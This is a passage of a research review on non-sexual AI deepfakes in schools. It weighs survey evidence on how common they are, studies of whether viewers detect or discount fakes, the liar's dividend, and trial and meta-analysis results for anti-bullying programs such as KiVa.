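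CDT repeated the survey in summer 2025 with 1,030 students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 36 percent of students had heard of a deepfake in the 2024–25 school year and 12 percent had heard of a sexual one. The figures were 27 and 8 percent among teachers, and 27 and 10 percent among parents. The chapter on deepfakes doesn't separate harmful non-sexual fakes from harmless ones, so the 24-point gap among students is less informative than the 2024 results. The survey also defined deepfakes as AI creations that are "incredibly realistic", so a student whose school had an obviously silly slander page could reasonably answer no.

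Laird and colleagues stress that students were much more likely to have heard of a deepfake if their school used AI in many ways (61 percent) than in few or none (16 percent). Part of the difference probably reflects how people fill in surveys, because the researchers measured a school's use of AI by how many items students ticked on a list, and students who tick many items on one list tend to tick many on the next. Schools that use more AI may well also have more fakes, or more students who recognize them.

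### What principals know

The figures for principals are less reliable. According to The Daily Perspective's *Students Are Using AI to Mock and Humiliate Teachers* (2026), an article written by an AI system, 13 percent of principals reported bullying with AI deepfakes, with rates of 20 percent in middle schools and 22 percent in high schools. The article covers "the 2023 and 2024 school years" but doesn't name the survey, the number of principals or the exact question. Its summary also contradicts its main text on the share of teachers with training in AI. The percentages are unconfirmed until someone traces them to a survey. If they are right, principals in about one in five secondary schools knew of at least one case, though the figures may include sexual deepfakes.

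Many cases never get that far. *Building More Trust in School Threat Reporting* (Diliberti, Moore and Jackson, 2025) compares two surveys by RAND, a US research organization. In October 2024, 99 percent of 961 principals were at least somewhat confident that someone who learned of a possible threat to the school would report it. In February 2025, only 11 percent of 1,250 students said that they and their peers reported all or most of the threats they saw or heard about, and 27 percent said students rarely reported them. Among students who gave any answer other than "often", 40 percent thought the main reason threats went unreported was that students didn't know whether they were serious enough.

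Those questions were about threats, so the results apply directly to fake threats and less directly to other fakes. Students are probably even less likely to report mockery, since a student who isn't sure that a shooting threat is worth reporting is unlikely to report a fake video of a teacher dancing.

British heads seem to see more cases, but the question they answered was very broad. *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) reported that two in five heads had experienced someone misusing pupils' images, manipulating them or using them in a blackmail attempt. A head might have answered yes because a criminal demanded money over a fake nude or because a student reposted a class photo without permission.

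Heads would also need a rule for counting incidents. Thomas Michael, a safeguarding lead at a school in the West Midlands of England, found a deepfake video of himself. He told Schools Week that pupils sent post requests to an anonymous TikTok account that published AI memes, and that the account came back after being closed. A head could record that as one incident, one for each account or one for each meme. In a survey that covered only whether anything had happened, the school would give the same answer as a school with a single fake picture.

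### Whether fakes are becoming more common

Netsafe's complaint records give the clearest sign of growth. About 3 in every 1,000 reports mentioned generative AI in 2024, and about 14 did in the first half of 2026. The fastest-growing category was impersonation, defamation and harassment that is neither sexual nor part of a scam, which includes deepfakes of teachers, fake profiles and cloned voices. Its share of AI reports nearly tripled, and Netsafe attributes much of the increase to a wave of school deepfakes. If the two changes cover the same period, such complaints became more than ten times as common per 1,000 reports, though there may have been only a handful at the start. Including sexual fakes, Netsafe recorded fewer than ten school cases in 2024 and over thirty between January and June 2026, and one account's video got over 150,000 views.

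Among 13- to 17-year-olds, reports involving AI were still overwhelmingly about sexual images. The two findings are compatible if schools and teachers make most of the complaints about non-sexual fakes, or if teenagers go to an outside organization only about things they consider very serious. The survey partly supports the second explanation, since very few respondents would turn first to a formal support service. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how many students have been targeted by a mocking video.

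The records have other weaknesses. A complaint mentions AI only if someone recognized it, and publicity can raise the number of complaints without any change in the number of fakes. The breakdown by type is also unclear. Netsafe and its partners write that sexual images made up just over half of AI reports in 2024 and that scams were the largest category throughout. Both statements can be true only if some reports fall into more than one category.

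Press counts show slower growth and a larger share of sexual fakes. *ИИ стал новым школьным оружием. 71% дипфейков связаны с сексуальным контентом* (Antipov, 2026) describes an analysis by the news site Cybernews of 83 publicly reported incidents in schools, colleges and universities since January 2025. Seventy-one percent were sexual, so about 24 were not. Students made the fakes in 57 percent of cases and school staff in 18 percent. Cybernews counted 41 incidents in 2025 and 42 in 2026 up to September 16.

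Forty-two incidents worldwide in eight and a half months is very few compared with the thirty-odd school cases that Netsafe logged in one small country in six months. Journalists seldom hear about clips in group chats, and when they do, they are more likely to report a sexual deepfake of a child than a rude video of a principal, so the 71 percent is a share of news coverage. American students in the CDT survey were slightly more likely to have heard of a damaging non-sexual fake than of a sexual one.

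Summaries of complaints can also make AI look more common than it is. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target School Communities in Australia* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes more than 100 cases from the Australian regulator as malicious AI-created videos, memes and child sexual exploitation material. If these are the reports the regulator received early in 2026 about anonymous school accounts, some accounts had posted only ordinary memes or invented stories.

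In CDT's surveys, the share of students who had heard of a deepfake fell from 40 to 36 percent, a drop at the edge of statistical significance for samples of this size. Over the same year, the share of parents who had heard of one rose from 17 to 27 percent. Fakes are unlikely to have spread that fast without students noticing, so it is more likely that parents caught up with what their children already knew.

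However, when the UN's special representative on violence against children consulted more than 30,000 children across every region, about two-thirds said that cyberbullying had increased, according to UN News' *An ‘alarming’ two-thirds of children say cyberbullying has increased*. The representative's office also warned that people increasingly use deepfakes to humiliate, threaten and exploit children. But the two-thirds figure covers all cyberbullying, and children's belief that it has increased is weak evidence that it has. The article gives no rate for fakes.

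### A question that would measure them

A better survey would describe the act and leave out the word "deepfake", which some students use only for sexual images and others use for anything made with AI. It could ask, "In the past 12 months, has anyone shared a picture, video or voice recording that made you seem to do or say something you didn't?" A separate item could cover fake accounts and messages in the student's name. Students who say yes would answer short follow-up questions about whether the fake was sexual, whether the maker used AI (with "I don't know" as an option), how many people saw it and whether anyone believed it.

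Researchers should also ask about intent in a follow-up question, rather than in the main question as the Australian survey did. They would need to ask whether the student had agreed to the fake and how it made them feel, or the clips that friends make of each other for fun would inflate the rate. They should ask teachers the same questions about themselves. They should also ask students whether they had made or forwarded a fake, because most of the people who spread one didn't make it.

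The sample would have to be large, since few students are targets in any one year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 4 percent, researchers would need about 5,300 randomly chosen students in each of the two years, more than the 3,454 children in the Australian survey. If they sampled 100 students per school, and schools differed as much as in the earlier clustering example, they would need nearly 16,000 a year. It would be cheaper to add the question to a survey that already reaches that many, such as the WHO study of 279,000 young people.

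## Why fakes hurt, and whether they hurt more than other cyberbullying

How a fake affects the student in it depends largely on how other people react. Viewers may believe the fake, or know it is fake and enjoy it anyway. The student may be unable to disprove it or to find out who made it. Copies may keep reappearing, and adults may decide that the fake did no harm because the event it shows never happened. Researchers have tested the first two of these routes to harm, mostly with fakes of strangers and politicians, and have hardly tested the others.

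### Viewers who believe the fake

People are poor at telling AI pictures from photographs, at least when researchers pick hard examples. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, showed 165 people sets of 20 difficult images, and they classified 54 percent correctly, barely better than guessing. Studies using other pictures have had different results. *What you see is not what you get anymore* summarizes one study in which more than 50,000 people recognized 76 percent of synthetic photographs, and another in which 3,002 people scored slightly below 50 percent. In an experiment with faces, people got 48 percent right without training and 59 percent after learning which flaws to look for.

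Cloned voices are also hard to detect. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80 percent of the time and correctly identified an AI voice only about 60 percent of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners leaned toward calling clones human, even though the researchers had made them cheaply from limited recordings. Brief training may not help. After training, listeners in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* showed different brain responses to real and cloned speech but were no better at telling them apart.

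Fake video is sometimes easier to recognize. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips, half of them real. They recognized 79 percent of the clips animated from a still picture as fake, but only 43 percent of those generated from a typed description. Students usually start from a photo of the target, so the higher figure is more relevant to them, although the clips showed historical footage, film scenes and nature rather than classmates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), fakes that combine video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone, and the Carmel and Pikesville cases suggest the same.

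Most of these studies tested adults. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), a summary of research by the UK communications regulator, reports that 52 percent of UK teenagers feel confident that they can recognize AI content. A quarter of those confident teenagers failed to identify the AI image that researchers showed them. The test was limited because it used only one image and gave none of the context that classmates have when a picture shows someone they know.

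In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), US middle schoolers at a summer camp played a chat game. Each round put three students in a chat with three bots that imitated them, and the students voted on who was a bot. They voted correctly 79 percent of the time on the first day and 87 percent on the second, even though the researchers had by then given the bots more personal details. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a student would pick a bot 60 percent of the time by voting at random for anyone but herself, and she could easily spot the bot that was imitating her. The students also knew that there were bots in the chat, whereas people who see a fake usually don't know that it might be one.

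The students improved on the second day by asking far more questions that a bot couldn't answer, such as the color of the wall or somebody's full last name. Students can similarly check a fake of a classmate by asking whether she was at school that day. Tests with pictures of strangers therefore probably overstate how easily a fake fools the target's friends. They are a better guide to how easily it fools students in other years, who know her only by sight.

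*Why Schools Need to Wake Up to the Threat of AI 'Deepfakes'* (Banerji, 2024) reported a nationally representative US survey of more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders, run in September 2024. Sixty-seven percent believed that a deepfake had misled their students, while only 9 percent said they had been misled by one themselves. Neither number measures how often people fall for fakes, because educators can't see what their students believed and people who are still fooled don't know it. The 9 percent is therefore probably too low. The question also wasn't limited to fakes of people at school, so a student who fell for a fake of a politician would count.

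### Viewers who know it is fake

A fake can damage someone's reputation even after viewers learn that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 adults. In the first two, participants watched an invented local official confess to taking a bribe, and in the third, an invented vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some saw a real video of an actor and others saw a deepfake with the same script. Some were warned beforehand that the video was a deepfake. The table gives the share in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

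| Video | No warning | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 87% | 47% |
| Bribe, real | 90% | 66% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 88% | 56% |
| Eating meat, real | 83% | 79% |

The warning helped, but about half of the people who got it before watching a deepfake still relied on the confession. When noise from a slot machine covered the official's incriminating words, only 10 percent used the video to conclude that he was guilty. Some participants may not have believed the warning, but in the first experiment, 54 percent of those who accepted that the video was fake still used it to conclude that he was guilty.

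However, participants knew nothing else about the official, and some may have treated the fake confession as a clue about a made-up story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this possibility. Classmates have known the girl in the stolen-money picture for years, so a warning should work better on them.

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) avoids this problem with an experiment about real politicians, involving more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. According to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), some participants watched a deepfake of the US politician Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the Capitol rioters, or of a moderate Dutch politician attacking immigrants. These viewers found the videos much less believable than real speeches but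 still thought less of the politicians. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the videos but didn't repair the politicians' reputations, which had largely recovered on their own by the end of the week.

If the result carries over to schools, a target could lose standing with friends who know that the video is fake, at least for a few days. Even a short loss can matter, because a girl can lose her place at a lunch table within a week.

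Neither experiment tested mockery, such as the clip of the boy crying in a nappy. Such a clip contains no claim that a warning could correct. The deepfakes that children aged 8 to 15 most often encountered were "funny or satirical" (58 percent), according to Ofcom research summarized by SWGfL, a UK online safety charity. No experiment seems to have measured how a mocking clip affects the person in it.

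### Denial, anonymity and returning copies

A target who denies a fake has to prove that something didn't happen, and viewers know that a guilty person would deny it too. Explanations can work when viewers trust the source. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes planted false memories of invented political scandals, but a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable effect on beliefs or memories after the researchers told participants the truth. That explanation came from the people who had made the deepfakes. A bullied student rarely gets one from the maker, who has the strongest reason to keep quiet.

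Even a convincing correction may not restore the target's position. Banerji reported that the Baltimore County school district cleared Eric Eiswert, the Pikesville principal, but placed him at another school after students and parents reacted strongly.

Anonymity hurt targets of bullying before AI. In *I felt angry, but I couldn’t do anything about it*, a study of 48 Taiwanese high school students, a 17-year-old described someone using an anonymous account to post a girl's photo on an unofficial school page and abuse her. The title, a quote from a participant, describes the helplessness well. AI adds little to this harm when a fake only mocks its target, but makes it worse when the fake is false evidence. If viewers believe a fake picture of a girl stealing money, they ask why she took it and don't think to look for whoever made the picture.

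Copies of a fake can reappear after the target thinks it is gone. *How Italian Middle School Adolescents Conceptualize and Navigate Cyberbullying* found that students considered sharing images without consent especially distressing because images are permanent and spread fast. They seldom mentioned impersonation. These answers reflect students' opinions about what is worst, not measured harm. In the experiment with politicians, American participants who saw the deepfake twice thought even worse of Pelosi, though they didn't find it more believable. The recovery within a week may therefore be optimistic for schools, where a clip can resurface months later.

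The idea that adults discount the harm has the least evidence. In Banerji's survey, more than half of educators were at least somewhat concerned that students would make deepfakes of classmates or staff, so most don't dismiss the problem in general. But over half had no training on deepfakes or rated their training as poor, and an untrained teacher might well tell a student to ignore a video because everyone knows it's fake. We don't know how often teachers do this.

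### Real recordings that people dismiss as AI

Fakes also make it easier to deny real recordings, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. If a girl films two boys threatening her on the bus, the boys can say the clip is AI, and some students will believe them or pretend to.

People already suspect that real material is AI-generated. Participants in *Synthetic Realities* mistook 36 percent of the real clips for AI. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of how teenagers experience AI, quotes a poster who had spent hours on a piece of writing that others dismissed as AI-generated: "How can I convince someone my writing is real?"

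False accusations make the suspicion worse. When Clark and Lewandowsky told viewers that the real video of the official was a deepfake, fewer concluded from it that he was guilty, though the drop in the influencer experiment was small enough to be chance. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) found that calling an authentic political speech misinformation or disinformation made it less credible, and that the effect lasted at least three days.

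A general reminder that deepfakes exist also made viewers less sure that the official was guilty, even though it didn't convince them that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such reminders. A school that warns students about deepfakes in an assembly could therefore make a student's recording of a real threat less convincing. Researchers have not measured how often students excuse themselves by claiming a real recording is fake, or whether teachers accept that excuse.

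### What the 2025 trauma study implies

The best evidence on whether some kinds of cyberbullying are worse than others comes from Hinduja and Patchin, who surveyed 5,005 US students aged 13 to 17 in 2023 and analyzed the 2,697 who had been cyberbullied at least once. Of that group, 87 percent reported at least one of the 18 listed behaviors, although Florida Atlantic University announced the figure as if it covered all teenagers.

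Students reported how often each behavior had happened to them and rated nine effects of the cyberbullying from "not at all" to "extremely". Most of the effects were trauma symptoms, such as poor sleep or a pounding heart at reminders of the cyberbullying. Hinduja and Patchin sorted the behaviors into five groups and calculated how strongly each group was associated with the trauma score, after adjusting for age, gender and race.

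| Group | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Indirect harassment, such as rumors and hurtful pictures or videos | 0.48 |
| Privacy violations, such as impersonation and stalking | 0.48 |
| Threats of harm | 0.45 |
| Abuse about race or religion, or with a sexual meaning | 0.44 |
| Exclusion from group chats, or encouraging others to gang up | 0.41 |

A coefficient of 0.45 means that students who scored one standard deviation higher on threats scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on trauma. The association for exclusion was almost as strong (0.41), and Hinduja and Patchin see no clear difference between the groups. The overall amount of cyberbullying was more strongly associated with trauma (0.56) than any single group was. Together with the background traits, it accounted for 32 percent of the variation in trauma.

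Twenty-three percent had experienced someone pretending to be them online and acting in a hurtful way. Hinduja and Patchin grouped impersonation with four other privacy violations, including stalking, so it has no coefficient of its own. They also grouped hurtful pictures (28 percent) and videos (19 percent) with rumors and comments. These two groups, which contain the behaviors most similar to fakes, have the highest coefficients, but only by a few hundredths, and each includes much that has nothing to do with fakes.

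This counts against the claim that fakes are inherently worse than other cyberbullying. If stalking, rumors and exclusion are all associated with similar levels of trauma, the claim that fakes are an exception needs evidence. But the study didn't ask about AI, and two other problems also make it a weaker test than its headline suggests.

First, the types overlap. Hinduja and Patchin analyzed each group without holding the other four constant, and students who get threats usually get insults and rumors too. Based on the reliability of the 18-item list, answers to two items correlate at about 0.37 on average. If threats did all the damage, exclusion would still look harmful because it often happens to the same students.

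The second is that the published averages suggest inconsistent scoring. The averages for exclusion and indirect harassment match the share of students who answered yes, while the average for threats is too high to be a share and must reflect how often threats happened. If so, the coefficients compare whether exclusion or indirect harassment happened with how often threats did.

Hinduja and Patchin could use their existing data to check whether students who had been impersonated reported more trauma than others who had experienced the same amount of other cyberbullying. For now, their results fit the simpler explanation that some fakes are devastating because of how much other cyberbullying they set off. A single picture can bring rumors, hostile comments and exclusion from group chats within a day, and the total amount of cyberbullying was most strongly associated with trauma.

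### A new harm or a cheaper one

Pei, Wang and Chua, in *AI can be cyberbullying perpetrators*, argue that AI-generated cyberbullying is "uniquely harmful" because it increases the scale of abuse, hides its source and intensifies its psychological impact. They also think theories built around a human bully with a clear intention no longer fit. The argument is stronger for fake pictures and voices, because they seem to be proof in a way that a rumor doesn't. A fake picture also uses the target's own face, which she can't change.

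Others argue that bullies have always forged, impersonated and lied, and that AI has only made this easier. Jim Siegel, a technologist at the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, told Banerji that turning AI into a consumer product had led to a "Cambrian explosion" of existing problems.

Experiments mostly support this second view. Pei and colleagues showed 363 people pairs of sexist, racist or abusive messages, one written by a person and one by a language model, without saying which was which. Participants rated the AI messages at least as harmful as the human ones and could barely tell them apart. This shows that AI can write abuse as well as people can, which makes abuse easier to produce, but not that AI abuse causes a different kind of injury. Participants were also rating messages in a hypothetical scenario, not receiving them.

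In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, deepfakes were also not consistently better than plain text at spreading false claims. *Deepfakes Fool Voters — But Not More Than Headlines or Audio* summarizes a US study of 5,750 people with a similar result. Both studies used lies about politicians, and people expect scandals about politicians. A fake may matter more when it shows a quiet classmate stealing, because people may need more than a sentence to believe that. An experiment could test this by giving students the same false story about an unfamiliar pupil as a rumor, a screenshot or a video, but nobody seems to have run one.

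The liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake, is the best candidate for a new harm because it affects students who were never in a fake. Older forgeries also cast doubt on photographs, but before AI few people could have made a convincing video of a fight on a bus. The evidence suggests that humiliation and impersonation are old harms that AI has made easier to inflict. That is still serious because it could lead to more abuse, and Hinduja and Patchin's results suggest that the amount of abuse matters more than its type.

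### Missing evidence over time

According to Kasturiratna and colleagues, students who already feel depressed are more likely to be cyberbullied, and cyberbullying then worsens their symptoms. A single survey can't separate these two effects, so researchers follow the same students for months or years. *Sex Differences in the Association Between Childhood Cyberbullying Victimization and College Sexual* cites a meta-analysis of 27 such studies of ordinary cyberbullying, which linked victimization to later depression, anxiety, loneliness and sleep problems. *Longitudinal Evidence on Peer Victimisation and Persistent Mental Health Outcomes in Youth* describes a nationally representative US study in which repeated victimization, including internet harassment, predicted trauma symptoms two years later. Among Chinese adolescents, part of the effect came from intrusive thoughts about the bullying.

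There seems to be no comparable study of non-sexual fakes, but researchers could add a question about them to a study that is already running. *Cyberbullying, mental health, and substance use experimentation among early adolescents* draws on one such study, in which 9,799 US children answered questions about cyberbullying at about age 12 and had their mental health assessed a year later. If 3 percent of them became targets of a fake picture or video in a year, as in the Australian survey, researchers could follow nearly 300 targets. For now, the only figure for how long the harm lasts comes from American and Dutch viewers, who got over a fake of a politician in a week, and it measures the viewers' opinions, not the target's distress.

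## School programs and phone rules that aim to prevent cyberbullying

Schools can act before anyone makes a fake, mostly by changing how students treat each other. A whole-school program combines lessons, staff training, rules and the handling of cases, so that students meet the same approach in every classroom. On average, these programs reduce cyberbullying modestly. The trials measured abuse that students wrote, drew or photographed themselves, not AI fakes.

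### How KiVa works

Researchers at the University of Turku developed KiVa, a Finnish program for students aged 7 to 15, between 2006 and 2009. The government paid for a national rollout from 2009, and at its peak more than 90 percent of Finnish schools took part, according to *Facilitators and Barriers to the Sustainability of a School-Based Bullying Prevention Program*.

KiVa is based on the theory that children often bully to gain status and that onlookers reward them by laughing or doing nothing. When onlookers step in, the bullying tends to stop. The program therefore focuses mainly on the students who watch, as *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* explains.

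Teachers give whole classes lessons on how to recognize bullying and what to do when they see it, and students practice in computer games. The school also informs parents and assigns more adults to supervise students. Teachers get manuals and an online discussion forum.

A small team of staff handles each case. They talk to the target, then to the students who did the bullying, and agree with those students on what will change. They meet everyone again later to check whether those changes have happened. Meanwhile, the class teacher asks a few well-liked classmates to support the target, because bullying someone earns less status if popular students sit with them at lunch.

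In the invented case of the stolen-money picture, the lessons would have to influence thirty students in an evening group chat with no teacher present. The team could talk to the students who forwarded the picture, because recipients can see who sent it, but it couldn't talk to the boy who made it until somebody identified his anonymous account. KiVa's way of handling cases works best when the school knows who the bully is, which is more common with playground bullying than online.

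### What the KiVa trials found

The first randomized trial of KiVa took place in 78 Finnish schools in 2007 and 2008, with more than 8,000 students in grades 4 to 6. After nine months, based on students' reports about themselves, the odds of being bullied were 32 percent lower in KiVa schools and the odds of bullying others were 18 percent lower. The reductions were larger, at 45 and 22 percent, when classmates reported who was bullied and who bullied others.

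A later analysis of 18,412 Finnish students in grades 4 to 9 examined cyberbullying separately. According to *Impact of Cyberprogram 2.0 on Different Types of School Violence and Aggressiveness*, KiVa students reported being cyberbullied less often than students in the comparison schools. The program's effect on whether students cyberbullied others was less consistent and differed between grade groups.

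KiVa has had weaker or slower effects outside Finland. *A Large-Scale Replication of the Effectiveness of the KiVa Antibullying Program* describes a Dutch trial in 98 schools. After one year, most of the differences between KiVa schools and the others were small enough to be chance, but after two years bullying had clearly fallen more in the KiVa schools. An extended version of the program did no better than the ordinary one. A trial in Wales found no significant benefit.

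The largest British trial recruited 118 primary schools between 2019 and 2021. *The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa)* reports that the share of students who were bullied fell from 20.3 to 17.7 percent in KiVa schools and from 21.6 to 20.7 percent in the others. The fall was 1.7 percentage points larger in KiVa schools. Students in KiVa schools also showed more empathy, but they were no less likely to say they bullied others.

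Midway through the first Finnish trial, KiVa students were more likely than the comparison group to defend targets, and they had more empathy and stronger views against bullying. *Understanding the situation of bystanders to inform anti-bullying interventions* notes that all three differences had disappeared by the next round of questionnaires. KiVa students did, however, assist bullies less. For fakes this may be the more useful change, since forwarding a picture is a way of assisting, and a student who doesn't pass it on helps even without defending the target.

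### Programs built for cyberbullying

Media Heroes is a German set of classroom lessons taught by the school's own teachers. Students learn what cyberbullying is, how it feels to be a target, what the law says and what bystanders can do. Schools can choose a course of about ten weeks or a one-day version. *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying* (Bezerra, Florêncio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a trial of both versions. Media Heroes reduced cyberbullying of others in at least one analysis, though the results depended on the version. It had no significant effect on being cyberbullied. Students also bullied each other less face to face.

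Cyber Friendly Schools, an Australian program, ran for two years with students who started in grade 8. Reviewers agree that it worked but differ on when. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Whole-school Interventions* (Balasooriya Lekamge, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that cyberbullying was lower when the program ended and still lower a year later. *Characteristics and effectiveness of interventions to reduce cyberbullying* (Henares-Montiel, Pastor-Moreno and colleagues, 2023) reports that the effect on cyberbullying others appeared only at the follow-up. These descriptions can't both be right, so anyone citing the trial as evidence that effects last would need to check its data first.

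The Spanish program Prev@cib had a clearer result. *Effects of Intervention Program Prev@cib on Traditional Bullying and Cyberbullying* reports that cybervictimization fell among students who took the program while it rose in the control group. The program had a smaller effect on cyberbullying than on traditional bullying.

A Belgian trial tested Friendly ATTAC, a computer game in which students practice supporting the target of cyberbullying. The trial, one of the two most rigorous studies in the bystander review, found no significant effect on bullying, cyberbullying or bystander behavior. It is also the study closest in subject to the group chat in the invented case.

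Henares-Montiel and colleagues reviewed 36 interventions against cyberbullying. Of the 30 with a clear result on whether students cyberbullied others, 10 worked, 5 worked in part and 15 didn't. On whether students were cyberbullied, 18 of 32 worked. A program that worked in part might have helped boys but not girls, or grade 8 but not grade 7. Such partial results are weak evidence, because a researcher who checks both sexes, two grades and two dates will often find a significant result somewhere by chance. Counting successes this way can also make programs look worse than they are, since a small study can miss a real effect.

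### What the pooled results mean for 1,000 students

A meta-analysis avoids this problem by averaging the effects. The largest on cyberbullying, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration* (Joshua Polanin and colleagues, 2022), pools 50 studies with 45,371 participants. On average, programs reduced cyberbullying of others by 0.18 (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.28) and being cyberbullied by 0.13 (0.05 to 0.21), measured in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.

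In a school of 1,000 students, effects of this size would mean 39 fewer students cyberbullying others in a given month and 50 fewer being targeted. This estimate uses the Cyberbullying Research Center's latest survey, in which 16 percent of students had cyberbullied someone in the past 30 days and 33 percent had been cyberbullied. At those rates, the school would have 160 perpetrators and 330 targets without a program. The effect of −0.18 on perpetration converts to an odds ratio of 0.72, which lowers the odds of being a perpetrator from 160/840, or 0.190, to 0.137, or 121 students. The same steps with the effect of −0.13 on victimization give 280 targets.

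The table does this for the other reviews as well. The ranges in brackets come from the 95 percent intervals.

| Review | Perpetrators (160 without a program) | Targets (330 without a program) |
|---|---|---|
| Polanin and others, 2022 | 121 (103–139) | 280 (252–310) |
| Gaffney and others, 2019 | 136–144 | 284 |
| Balasooriya Lekamge and colleagues, 2025 | 107 (82–129) | 270 (225–309) |
| Bezerra and colleagues, 2026 | 149 (98–224) | not pooled |

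Hannah Gaffney's 2019 review of cyberbullying programs found that they reduced cyberbullying others by 10 to 15 percent and being cyberbullied by about 14 percent, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of interventions to decrease cyberbullying perpetration* (Kamaruddin, Ma’rof and colleagues, 2023). A separate 2021 review by Gaffney and colleagues found similar effects on face-to-face bullying, with reductions of 18 to 19 percent in bullying others and 15 to 16 percent in being bullied.

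The three reviews that estimate the effect on targets agree closely, implying that a program spares between 46 and 60 of the 330. The reviews disagree about perpetrators, with estimates ranging from 11 to 53 fewer.

Programs also vary widely around the average. Polanin, Espelage and Grotpeter (2020), in an earlier report of the same title to the US Department of Justice, estimated that programs' true effects on how much students cyberbully others have a standard deviation of about 0.24, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly a fifth of programs do nothing or make cyberbullying slightly worse, so a school that chooses a program only because programs work on average could choose one of these.

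Kamaruddin and colleagues also write that Polanin's programs could reduce cyberbullying of others by 76 percent, but the effect sizes imply a reduction of about 24 percent at the baseline used here.

### Why the reviews disagree

The bystander review, which seems to differ from the others, contains very little evidence on cyberbullying. Bezerra and colleagues found 23 studies of programs that involve bystanders and pooled the results for each outcome separately. The programs cut the risk of bullying others face to face by a quarter (risk ratio 0.75, interval 0.60 to 0.95) and the risk of being bullied by 37 percent (0.63, interval 0.40 to 0.99). For cyberbullying others, the risk ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.61 to 1.40), based on only two studies, the Finnish KiVa analysis and the Friendly ATTAC game. That interval is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or considerable harm. Bezerra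 and colleagues rate the certainty as very low and call the result inconclusive.

They rate the certainty of the two face-to-face results as high, which seems generous. Each result comes from three studies. For the result on being bullied, one of the three scored 4 out of 28 on their own quality checklist, and the interval almost reaches 1.

Balasooriya Lekamge and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their review, whole-school programs lowered the odds of being cyberbullied by 25 percent and the odds of cyberbullying others by 37 percent, but had no significant effect on bullying in person. They included only randomized trials with students aged 12 to 18, whereas more than half of the bystander studies included children in grades 4 to 6. Only five of their 28 trials tested anti-bullying programs. Ten tested programs against smoking, alcohol or drugs, and eight tested programs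 that tackled several risks at once. The cyberbullying results therefore rest on a small subset of the trials.

The reviews disagree partly because their estimates are imprecise. In a school with 160 perpetrators, odds that are 37 percent lower amount to a risk ratio of about 0.67, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.81. The bystander review's interval starts at 0.61, so both results are compatible with the same true effect, such as a risk ratio of 0.75. Polanin and colleagues found an effect close to that with far more studies.

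Polanin's team also searched differently. They emailed 600 researchers to ask for unpublished cyberbullying results, got 75 replies and added three studies. Their search ran until August 2019, while Gaffney's ended in 2017. Different baseline rates may also explain part of the gap between the two reviews, since a given d means a smaller percentage reduction where cyberbullying is common.

A more practical disagreement is about whether a school needs a program aimed at cyberbullying. The 2020 report concluded that it does, because programs without that aim had no significant effect on cyberbullying. But the average effect on cyberbullying others was −0.20 for programs that targeted cyberbullying and −0.15 (interval −0.30 to 0.01) for those that didn't, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.61). The second effect narrowly missed significance, which doesn't show that those programs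 have no effect. The report also counts KiVa, a general anti-bullying program, as targeting cyberbullying. MOSAIC's *Effective Interventions That Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration and Victimization* (2022), a summary of the 2022 article, likewise says that cyberbullying programs work moderately better. They may, but a school with a good general program has little reason to abandon it.

There is much less evidence from outside Europe, North America and Australia. Kamaruddin and colleagues could pool only four Asia-Pacific studies that measured cyberbullying of others, and found a tiny effect that was not statistically significant.

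The most recent overview, *Effectiveness of bullying prevention-associated interventions among children and adolescents* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), examined 30 meta-analyses of interventions against bullying and aggression. Of the 100 pooled effects extracted, 53 rested on evidence of very low strength and only 3 on evidence of high strength. The largest effects came from music and martial arts, mostly because those studies were small, so these results don't justify replacing KiVa with martial arts.

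### Which students benefit

The results for older students matter most for fakes, because nearly all the students in the known cases were in middle or high school. Hensums, de Mooij and colleagues (2022), in *What Works for Whom in School-Based Anti-bullying Interventions?*, obtained the original data on 39,793 students from ten studies, which let them compare groups of students. Programs lowered the odds of being bullied by 23 percent and of bullying others by 12 percent. Among children under 12, the odds of bullying others fell by 29 percent. For students aged 12 and over, combining the published coefficients gives an odds ratio for bullying others of about 1.02, which means no reduction.

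Hensums and colleagues suggest that teenagers bully for status more than children do and are less willing to accept adults' authority. If so, a teacher's lesson that bullying is wrong may have little effect, or may even make bullying more attractive. An Australian program that worked in grade 8 stopped working in grade 9, when students found it less relevant.

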